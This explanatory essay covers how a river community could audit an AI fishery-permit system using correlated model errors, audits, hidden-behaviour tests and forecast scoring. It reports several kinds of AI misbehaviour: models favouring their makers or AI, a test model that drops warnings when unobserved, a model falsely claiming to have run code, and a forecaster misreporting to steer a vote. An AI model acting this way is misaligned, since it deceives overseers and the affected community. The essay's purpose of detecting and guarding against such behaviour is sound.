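Now suppose a shared blind spot accounts for 15 of those 20 points. All three models miss the harms in the blind spot. Of the other 85%, each misses 5/85, or about 5.9%, independently. The chance that all three miss a harm is then

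0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.15

or about 15%, nearly 19 times as high. With 50 real harms, the models would all overlook seven or eight instead of, most likely, none. A second model lowers the share missed from 20% to 15.3%, and a third to 15.0%. A hundred more models with the same blind spot couldn't push it below 15%.

The same figures show how reassuring it is when models don't mention a suspected harm. Suppose the people think the harm is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and the models never report an imaginary harm. If one model doesn't mention the harm, the probability that it is real falls from 50% to 17% (0.2/1.2). If three independent models don't mention it, the probability falls to 0.8%. With the shared blind spot, it falls only to 13%, so the two extra models add very little.

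Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, more useful than the weak reassurance the assembly gets from agreement. In the blind-spot case, about seven of the 50 harms would appear on only one or two of the three models' lists, and the assembly would see each of these as a difference between the lists.

For the same reason, the assembly shouldn't settle differences by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, and although the vote didn't show which one, a lawyer could often find out by looking up the disputed provision. Some disagreements will be false alarms, because a model can give different answers to the same question on different days. Asking each model several times shows how much of the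 disagreement comes from this variation.

### What 241 models said about the risk from AI

An extreme case of agreement concerns AI itself. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. He took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. He asked every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered, all on a single day in November 2026.

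| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models also agreed about the cause. In 88% of answers it was loss of control over AI.

The question may be less settled than it looks from the left-hand column alone. Kauk argues that the answers are probably not independent judgements. The models have likely learned from the same writing, including published polls of experts, and their developers' later training may have pushed them towards similar answers. In 18% of the explanations, the model referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or the like. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

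More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models agreed with each other more closely. He allows that both patterns could mean models are gaining some real understanding of what AI can do, but newer models may equally agree because they share more training text. He used only one English prompt, and nobody knows the right answer, so the study can't show whether 10% is too high or too low.

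If errors on this question were as correlated as those of Hossain and colleagues' three judges, 241 models would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones under the formula. Nobody has measured that correlation, but the example shows how little a large number of models may add. In the river case, it makes sense for the assembly to ask where an agreed figure came from. If five models forecast a 10% fall in the trout stock but all rely on one ministry survey, the assembly has evidence from only one survey.

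### Is a rival's model an opponent?

A rival company's AI model could help on a question such as whose counter misses fewer fish, because the rival would like the people to refuse this system and some models favour their makers. But both companies gain if river peoples hand their permits to AI. They therefore have the same interest in whether any computer should do the elders' work, and in Krishna and Morgan's model a second adviser with the same bias adds nothing.

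Some evidence suggests that AI models share a bias in favor of AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the top-five lists, usually in first place. When the models estimated salaries from job descriptions, changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10%, although the real pay difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. All 11 models overestimated pay for AI jobs more than for comparable non-AI jobs.

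Salaries are very different from catch limits, and models that put a 10% chance on catastrophe are hardly uncritical of AI. They may readily repeat the well-known dangers and still assume that a permit office should have software. The assembly should therefore also look for critics outside the industry, such as a fishing community that tried a similar system and gave it up.

### A model the community runs itself

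The people could also install an open-weight model on their own computer, since the developers of such models publish the files needed to run them. The company couldn't read their questions, and nobody could change the version before the vote. Any local knowledge they added would stay in the community.

Running an open-weight model locally gives a community control over the model but doesn't remove what it has learned. Seven of the 11 models in Trabelsi and colleagues' study were open-weight and ran locally, and they had the same bias. In Kauk's study, open-weight models gave much the same risk estimates as the others.

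A small model may still make different errors from the leading ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). A small model could therefore be a useful extra source of concerns if someone competent sorts through its false alarms. It would be a bad choice as the community's only source of advice, particularly if it works poorly in their language.

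The main costs are a suitable computer, reliable electricity and a technician who doesn't work for the company. Consulting commercial models is cheap by comparison. Kauk's 3,330 short queries cost about $35. A 300-page file might contain 150,000 word fragments, so 20 conversations about it would involve three million. At the prices in his study, that would cost between 10 cents and $48 per model, plus the charge for the answers.

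### A blind comparison for the fishery

The assembly could run the check in the following order, before anyone publishes the company's own list of harms.

1. An independent technician removes the names of the company, its system and the developer from the file, and writes "the operator" and "the software" instead.
2. The elders, the families at the river mouth and the fisheries scientist write down the harms they expect. They do this before reading any model's answer, because after that their view would no longer be independent.
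3. The technician gives the file to three commercial models from unconnected developers and to the community's own model. She asks each for possible harms in four different ways, five times each, always in a new conversation.
4. The company's system answers the same questions twice, once about the file without names and once about itself by name.
5. Two people compare the lists. Every harm that is missing from the list the system gave about itself by name goes to a human expert, even if only one model or one fisher raised it. When the two can't agree whether a harm matches, it goes to the expert too.
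6. Only now does the technician show the models the system's own list and ask what it lacks. She records these answers separately.

Removing the names makes it harder for a model to favour its maker, but the model may still recognise the product from technical details. The technician should therefore finish by asking each model to guess who made the product. If the company's system lists 14 harms for an unnamed product in step 4 but only nine for itself, the assembly should ask about the five it left out.

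The models must not see each other's answers either. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had teams of identical models estimate quantities, then revise their estimates after seeing their teammates'. Three rounds reduced the spread of estimates within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. If the models saw each other's answers, the assembly would therefore lose disagreement as a warning sign and gain almost no accuracy.

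Rewording the question helps because some of the similarity between answers comes from the question itself. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how alike models' open-ended answers are, and found that changing the prompt reliably made them more varied. The technician might ask separately what could go wrong for the fish, for a widow with one net, for an elder, and after the company has gone bankrupt.

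Part of the result might look like this.

| Harm | Company's system | Other models, out of 4 | People on the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower river closes for months in a drought | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| The counter misses fish in muddy water | No | 3 | Yes |
| The company goes bankrupt and nobody can set limits | No | 1 | No |
| Permits for individuals break up crews that share a net | No | 0 | Yes |

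The last three harms go to experts. The lawyer checks the bankruptcy risk and finds that the contract has no clause for it. A majority vote among the five AI systems would have discarded this risk. None of the systems raised the last harm, which concerns the sharing of nets, because this is a local custom and nobody had put it in the file. If the assembly had relied on the systems, it would have seen complete agreement and missed this harm.

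The experts mark each harm as serious, unfounded or unknown, and give their reasons in public. They can also estimate how much weight to give the fact that no model identified a particular harm. Suppose they collect 40 harms that occurred under automated schemes elsewhere, and give the models only the documents from before each scheme began. The company's system and an outside model each miss eight, or 20%. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to miss the same harm in about 1.6 cases (40 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they both miss the same six, that is nearly four times as many, and the community would do better to spend its remaining money on another week of the scientist's time than on a fifth model.

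## Commissioning an independent audit

Other models can suggest what might go wrong with the fishery system, but they can't show what it does. To find that out, the community needs an audit, in which people who don't answer to the developer examine the system using tests and records as well as its own statements. For example, an auditor could feed it 500 old permit applications and count the refusals. Her count wouldn't depend on the system's description of itself, so it would be valid even if the system were biased, persuasive or unable to describe its own behavior accurately.

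The people's experts carried out a small audit when they ran the system on past seasons to test its predictions. A full audit costs more and needs records that only the company holds, so the people should settle its terms before it starts.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can decide not to hire her again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how this affects audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting factories there had to submit a yearly audit, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose her certificate. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on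 average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories. About half, chosen by lot, moved to a new system for two years, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
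3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported pollution within the legal limit when the repeat measurement showed it was above the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, the share was 23 percentage points lower, or about 6%. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut their emissions the most.

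Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported differently depending on who paid it and who checked its work, so the difference between the systems didn't arise simply because honest auditors had replaced dishonest ones.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. A higher fee alone leaves room for bribes, repeat checks do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in work, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. The auditors in Gujarat measured known pollutants against legal limits, whereas no law sets how often a permit system may wrongly refuse a fisher. A second team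 on the river could repeat a test exactly and still disagree with the first about whether the result was a failure, unless both used the same written definition of failure.

For the fishery, the company could pay the full cost into a fund before anyone picks the auditor. The FPIC standards favour experts the people choose, while in Gujarat nobody with a stake in the result chose the auditor. The assembly can combine the two approaches by approving a list of, for example, five qualified auditors and drawing one by lot. The draw also protects the people by keeping the project's fiercest opponents from picking the auditor. If they did, she might shade her findings against the project, and its supporters would ignore her report. After the audit, a second team would repeat a fifth of the auditor's tests, and part of her fee would depend on how closely its results matched hers.

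The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. That removes one fault of the old system in Gujarat. However, the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire it the next year, and the Act's audit rules don't provide for a second team to repeat any of the work.

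According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a California agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that the law covers. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct, which could help an assembly draw up its list of five. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have extended this ban for another 12 months, but the summary of the final law does not mention the extension.

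An auditor can have ties to the company besides her fee. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its safety practices, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators who work inside AI companies shouldn't have other significant business with them. Personal ties may matter too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, isn't independent enough to check Anthropic. It quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. The assembly should therefore ask candidates about their friends, former employers and hopes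 of future work, as well as any shares they hold.

### What the auditor may see

The company will probably offer the auditor a login and let her ask questions. She can learn a lot this way, but each further kind of access can reveal something the answers don't.

| Access | What it could show on the river | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How the system handles the applications she thinks of | Habits that appear only in situations she didn't think of |
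| Internal workings | Hidden habits, and which program sets the limits | How the company's staff use the system |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded optimistic answers about the system | What it does with real applicants |
| Logs from earlier deployments | Refusals, errors and overrides in other fisheries | Effects that depend on this river and its customs |

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why an auditor may need more than a system's answers. The researchers trained five small models to behave badly in one situation only. One of them left out warnings about obvious dangers only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the bad behaviour, with 100 answers each time, but the five models showed it no more often than matching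 models without the hidden habits.

They then trained every model briefly on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, changing only about 5% of each model's adjustable numbers. The models that already had the habit picked it up faster than those that didn't. The method also worked on a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6, an openly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Changing 5% of its adjustable numbers produced 64% of the effect of changing all of them, compared with none for two other kinds of bad behaviour.

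A fishery system that behaved like the first model could describe the risks in public sessions, where the community keeps transcripts, but omit them in conversations on a grandmother's phone. The auditor would have to suspect this, because the method needs examples of the behaviour, but she wouldn't have to know what triggers it. The company might let her train a copy on its own computers so that it doesn't have to hand over the model. The method is new, and Kane and colleagues tried it only on models much smaller than the leading ones. They didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

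Some of what an audit should check lies outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release misses risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as how it monitors the model and responds to worrying behaviour. On the river, the auditor could send the company 20 complaints about refused permits and time the replies. She could also disconnect the system for a day during the busiest week of the fishing season, using a copy of the records, and see whether anyone can still issue a permit.

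The leading developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving this access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites a TechCrunch report.

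OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. The agreement with Apollo Research limits access to the models, periods and questions that both sides have agreed on, and OpenAI selects the employees whom the researchers may interview. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of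 partners but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised.

All this access is voluntary. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has there. A community that hasn't yet consented is in a stronger position than METR, because it can refuse the project until its auditor has seen the records. It should list those records in a written agreement and treat any the company withholds as a failed test.

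The local company may not have everything on the list. If it licenses the model, the training records belong to the developer on another continent, who has no reason to open them for a community of 2,000 people. The company can still hand over its own instructions, the program that calculates the limits, and the logs from other rivers. The logs are probably the most useful, since they record decisions about real fishers. They also contain information about other communities, so the company should remove the names and ask those communities for permission before sharing them.

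### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the auditor defines a failure as refusing a permit that the written rules allow, and finds none in her tests. If the system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. She looks for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. This value of p is a 95% upper limit, meaning that if the true rate were higher, at least 95 in 100 audits of this size would have found a failure.

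If the system makes 20,000 permit decisions a year, about ten for each person, the limits look like this.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

It takes about 3,000 clean runs to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and that rate would still mean 20 failures a year. A company that shows the assembly 300 clean runs hasn't shown much, because a system that fails once in 1,000 cases would get through 300 runs without a mistake 74% of the time.

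The people should decide whether 20 failures a year are tolerable. A quicker permit office may justify 20 fishers each losing a day while an elder corrects the mistake, but the failures are harder to justify if the same three families suffer all 20.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the cases the system will handle. An auditor could run 30 old applications 100 times each. If the system always decides the same application the same way, she has tested 30 cases, not 3,000, and the upper limit is back at 10%.

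Rare situations have the same problem. If only 2% of the 3,000 applications come from a drought, the auditor has 60 drought cases, and even if none of them fail, the upper limit on the failure rate in a drought is 5%. A dry year with 4,000 decisions could then bring up to 200 failures. She could instead divide the 3,000 applications equally among the ten situations that people fear most. If none failed, the upper limit would be 1% in each situation, but she could no longer claim 0.1% for the whole year. The fishers are better placed to choose between the two tests, because they know which mistakes they couldn't recover from.

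One failure in n runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need roughly 4,700 runs to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000. The company will want to repair the fault and carry on, but the repaired system is a new one, so the earlier clean runs no longer count in full. The agreement should state the number of runs from the start, or somebody may be tempted to stop when the results look good.

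### When a model grades the tests

Somebody has to decide whether each run was a failure. A simple program can compare a permit with the written rules, but it can't judge whether an explanation misled the applicant. A person would need 100 hours to grade 3,000 explanations at two minutes each, and the company may offer to have its own model grade them instead.

Developers rely on automated checks and have started asking outsiders to assess them. One of METR's two evaluations at OpenAI is meant to examine whether the company's systems can recognise dangerous or unexpected behaviour, although Infobae reported in November that its scope was still under discussion. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

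The fishery auditor has another reason to be careful, because Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. She could use a grader from an unconnected developer, as Kane and colleagues did when they had a Claude model grade the Qwen models in their first experiments. She would still need to know how often the grader misses a failure.

Checking a sample by hand tells her less than she might expect. Suppose the grader passes all 3,000 explanations and two people confirm 300 of them. By the same rule of three, up to 1% of the passes could still be wrong, or 30 explanations, so she can no longer claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. It is more efficient to hide known failures among the runs. If she plants 100 misleading explanations and the grader catches 95, it misses about one in twenty. Finding no other failures in 3,000 runs then gives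 an upper limit of about

3 / (0.95 × 3,000) ≈ 0.00105

which is nearly as good as a perfect grader. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones, so people who know how a company softens bad news should write them.

### Who may publish the results

An audit that the company can keep secret adds nothing to what the people know. It can also mislead them if the company commissions several and releases only one. If a bad system has a 20% chance of passing any one audit by luck, the chance that it passes at least one of five is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The company should therefore declare every audit before it begins, including audits of the same system on other rivers.

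Current agreements differ considerably in how freely evaluators can publish. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications and may ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can publicly describe the cuts and say whether it considers them justified. But UA.News reports that evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need its permission to publish. OpenAI lets Apollo Research publish its own conclusions but may limit how much of the supporting evidence becomes public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement.

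In Illinois, a developer will have 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a copy of the report. The developer may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

On the river, the people and the company could receive the report on the same day. The company would have two weeks to point out factual errors, and the auditor would print its objections beside her findings but wouldn't have to accept them. The people, not the company, should decide whether she leaves something out to protect a family's privacy or the location of a spawning pool. The report also needs a page on what she asked to see and didn't get. An interpreter should read out the findings at the assembly, because a 200-page report in the national language would reach very few of the people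 it concerns.

### Why a developer's audit doesn't cover the river

None of these laws and pledges provides for a study of what an AI system would do to a particular community. The audits in Illinois will examine whether a developer follows the state's rules on "catastrophic risk", which means a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. If the fishery system halved the income of all 2,000 people over eight years, the harm would not meet this definition. The audit requirement probably would not cover the company on the river, because it applies only to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train the largest models.

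The work at OpenAI concerns whether models undermine the controls on them, and how well the company would notice if they did. Research on AI audits often has a similar focus. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers safety and security practices at leading AI companies. California's registry sets rules for auditors but doesn't require anyone to visit the communities an AI system may affect.

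A second Californian law, SB 813, could leave slightly more room for assessing effects on communities. It creates a framework for outside assessments of AI systems' safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before the bill reached its final form, described a commission that would write the standards for these assessments. One set would cover compliance with Californian law, and a more demanding set would reflect emerging best practice. Such a commission could conceivably include effects on communities in its standards, but the analysis describes no requirement to do so.

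An audit of the developer can still help. If METR reported that the underlying model hides its mistakes, the community would want to know before letting it work on their permits. But a favourable report on the model would leave almost all their questions about the river unanswered.

### The people an audit needs besides engineers

Even thousands of test runs differ from real use, where applicants argue, share phones and learn what to write on the form. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. No computer test can measure slow changes in how people live, so the community needs a human impact assessor, someone trained to study how a project changes people's income, work, health and relations with each other.

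She might spend several weeks in the villages before the auditor runs any tests. She would record who fishes where, who shares nets with whom, which households depend on the smoked fish in the last month of winter, and how people settle disputes over a pool. The auditor would use her notes to choose which cases to test and to see where the written rules already differ from what people do. The notes would also show who stands to lose, which can't be seen from a failure rate for the whole river.

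If another community has used a similar system for five years, the assessor should go there too. She could ask how many families still share nets and how often people take quarrels to an elder, then ask the same questions in a comparable village that never had the system. Suppose children of 12 can name nine of the 30 local pools in the first village and 17 in the second. The system may have caused the difference, but so may a new road or a boarding school, and she can't separate these causes by comparing only two villages. She would also need to know what both villages were like before the system arrived, and older residents may be the only source for that.

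The audit team should also include local knowledge holders, paid from the company's fund like its other members, because they can recognize errors an auditor would miss. For example, an auditor might find that the system refused 14 applications made in the name of a man who died nine years ago. She would naturally count these refusals as successes, because a dead man can't fish. An elder could tell her that the man's sons still apply in his name because the whole crew inherited his net, and that everyone on the river accepts this. The refusals followed the written rules, but they would then count as failures, or at least as a sign that the rules are wrong.

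Elders can also be wrong or have an interest in the result. Those who divide up the fishing grounds today would lose authority to the system, so they may judge its mistakes harshly. The team should include people who have less to gain from the current arrangement, such as young fishers, women who smoke and sell the catch, and families who have often lost disputes over pools. If they and the elders disagree about whether the system failed, the auditor should report both views and the number of cases involved.

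## Checking forecasts after the decision and reopening consent

An audit ends before the vote, but the most important forecasts can't be checked until years later. People could then check them the way they check weather forecasts. If a weather office gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them, and anyone can count the rainy days.

However, a weather forecast doesn't change the rain, whereas the fishery system's forecasts about itself affect whether the people admit it. Whichever they choose, nobody will see how the river would have done under the other choice. Once the system is running the fishery, it can also influence the outcomes it predicted.

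### How a penalty for errors can reward a false forecast

Suppose the people ask a forecaster how likely the fish stock is to be healthy in five years, first under the present rules and then with the system. The forecaster might be the system itself, if its developers use the results to train it, or the company, if it pays a fine for errors. The true probabilities are 0.5 under the present rules and 0.1 with the system. The people will choose whichever option gets the higher forecast.

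After five years, they record a healthy stock as 1 and an unhealthy one as 0. The penalty is the squared difference between this result and the forecast for the option they chose. This is a sensible way to score weather forecasts, because when a forecast can't affect events, reporting the honest probability minimizes the expected penalty.

If the forecaster tells the truth, the people keep the present rules. The stock is then equally likely to be healthy or not, so the expected penalty is

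0.5 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5)² = 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25

Now suppose the forecaster reports 0.05 for the present rules and still gives the true 0.1 for the system. The people admit the system, and the expected penalty is

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

The lie reduces the forecaster's penalty by almost two thirds, and the chance of a healthy stock falls from 50% to 10%. Nobody can catch the lie, because the present rules are no longer in force and the only forecast that people can check was honest.

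When a forecaster honestly reports a probability p, its expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. The forecaster therefore does best if the people choose the more predictable option, whether it's good or bad. It has this incentive even if it doesn't favour its maker.

Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues show that it also arises in markets where experts are paid for improving each other's forecasts. In their example, a firm is choosing between solar and wind power. An expert knows that the other experts are too optimistic about solar but right about wind. If she says so, the firm invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she falsely says wind will fail, the firm invests in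 solar and pays her for her better solar forecast.

### Repairs that a consent process can't use

The known fix is to make the decision partly random, so that every option has some chance of being tested. The community could choose the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. It would then divide the penalty for a forecast error by the probability of the option chosen, so the penalty for an error about the unlikely option is multiplied by ten. Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who grades one random question per exam. Students prepare for every question if each might be graded and the less likely ones carry more weight.

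The division cancels out the chances, so the forecaster's average penalty is the sum of the expected squared errors of both forecasts. For truthful forecasts, this is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The false forecast of 0.05 for the present rules has an expected squared error of 0.4525, which raises the total to about 0.54, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying.

But this would mean that after the people had said no, the company would still have a one-in-ten chance of taking over the fishery, which is incompatible with a right to refuse. The chance can't be zero, and even if it were one in a million, any project that went ahead this way would lack consent. A draw that could only overturn a yes would respect the right to refuse, but it would create a new bias. The forecaster would be penalized on two forecasts after a yes and only one after a no, so it could gain by talking the people out of a good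 project.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, avoids the random draw by having the expert recommend an option and giving the expert a stake in the result, like a shareholder's in a firm. The expert then has a reason to want the best outcome rather than the most predictable one. In the river case, this would conflict with the rule that the system makes no recommendation. The method also can reward honest reports only of the recommended option's expected value, not of the probability of a particular disaster.

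The company's own interest is a bigger obstacle. Suppose it expects to make $400,000 if the people admit its system, and they promise it a bonus B if the stock is healthy in five years, whatever they decide. An honest forecast leads them to refuse, which gives the stock a 50% chance of being healthy and is worth 0.5B to the company on average. A false forecast leads them to accept, which lowers that chance to 10% and is worth 0.1B + $400,000. The honest forecast is worth more to the company only if 0.4B is more than $400,000, so the bonus must exceed $1 million. The people would then owe the company over $500,000 on average, even though they had refused its system.

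*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scoring rules for experts who care about the decision. Chen and colleagues describe these rules as compensating the expert when the decision goes against its wishes. Here that would mean paying the company for its lost contract. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead scores two forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Neither gains an advantage by steering the community towards a predictable option. However, if both forecasters come from companies that sell such systems, both still gain if the community says yes.

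### When a forecast changes the river

A forecast can change what it predicts even when there is no choice between options. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). For example, a bank that thinks a customer may default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

On the river, people may obey closures more readily if they think the fish will recover. Suppose the chance of a healthy stock is 0.2 plus half the probability the system announces. If it announces 0.4, the chance is 0.4, so the forecast is correct once people react to it, with an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it announces zero, people give up on the closures and the chance falls to 0.2. That forecast is wrong and harmful, but its expected penalty is lower, at 0.2 × 1² = 0.20.

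*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast can influence the outcome, an expert generally gets the best score by reporting something other than what they believe. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the gap between report and belief arbitrarily small. The paper proves that no scoring rule can do this when there are more than two outcomes, such as a healthy, declining or collapsed stock.

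After the people admit the system, it can more directly make its own forecasts come true. If it forecasts a catch of 40 tonnes and then sets the limit at 40, the forecast will probably be right even if the river could safely have yielded 60. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively stable if it remains the best one given the results it brings about, and they point out that a stable prediction needn't be the most accurate one. It also needn't be good for anyone. A system that learned from its own records could correctly forecast 40 tonnes every year while keeping families poorer than necessary.

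The same applies to measures the company controls. A forecast of fewer than 50 complaints a year will come true if the software files most complaints as "questions".

### A register of forecasts

The people can still learn a lot from forecasts if they write them down before the vote and don't tie any payment to how the forecasts score. Each entry in the register needs a date, a measure and a threshold. Someone other than the system or its owner must take the measurements, including once before the project starts, for comparison.

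| Forecast before the vote | Date | Who measures it, and how | Result that reopens consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25,000 trout in the lower river (80%) | September of years 1, 3 and 5 | The people's fisheries scientist, in clear water, always by the same method | Fewer than 20,000 |
| Families at the river mouth lose no more than 5% of their income (70%) | End of every season | The people's economist, from the families' own records | A loss of more than 10% |
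| The system grants 98% of the permits that the rules allow (90%) | Every three months | The auditor, from 200 applications drawn by lot | Less than 95% |
| Children still know the pools (no forecast, since the system said it couldn't tell) | Years 2 and 5 | Elders and a teacher ask 12-year-olds to name 30 pools | Five fewer names than before, on average |

The people choose the thresholds themselves. If the company's forecast set the thresholds, the company would have a reason to forecast something it could easily beat. The scientist, the opposing advocate and the elders should enter their forecasts too, so that everyone who influenced the decision faces the same test.

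Suppose the system gave 20 forecasts a probability of 80% each, and only ten came true. If the forecasts were independent and the probabilities right, a result this poor would happen less than three times in 1,000. But a single drought can make the forecasts for fish, income and permits all wrong at once, so people need to know why these forecasts failed before they distrust the system's other forecasts. If the fish stock is healthy in year 5, the forecast was right, but the stock might have been just as healthy under the elders.

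A trial can help with that comparison, provided the people agree to it and can undo any harm. In the safest kind, the system spends a season recording the limits it would set while the elders' decisions stay in force. This tests its fish counts and its judgement but doesn't show how people would react to its rule. Next, the system could handle some of the permits in the quiet months, with a clerk able to reverse any refusal the same day. A coin toss each morning could decide whether the clerk or the system handles the applications, which is acceptable because the people have agreed to both possibilities.

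They shouldn't run a trial on the spawning closure. If the system is wrong, that year's young fish are gone. Suspending the elders' authority for three years could be just as hard to undo.

### Consent that continues after the vote

Under the United Nations Working Group's 2026 guidance, consent is a continuing process, and a change in a project's parameters or a new impact may require a further FPIC process. The Working Group is firmer with companies, recommending that they seek consent again if they plan to change the project's scope or can foresee additional impacts. A company that breaks the conditions may have to modify, suspend or end the project and repair the harm.

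According to the guidance, the agreement should be binding and should set points for review and conditions for suspending it or withdrawing consent. Independent monitors should then check whether the project has stayed within the agreed limits, whether its effects on human rights match the predictions, and whether it has caused reprisals or divisions among the people. The forecast register would give the monitors specific predictions to compare with the results.

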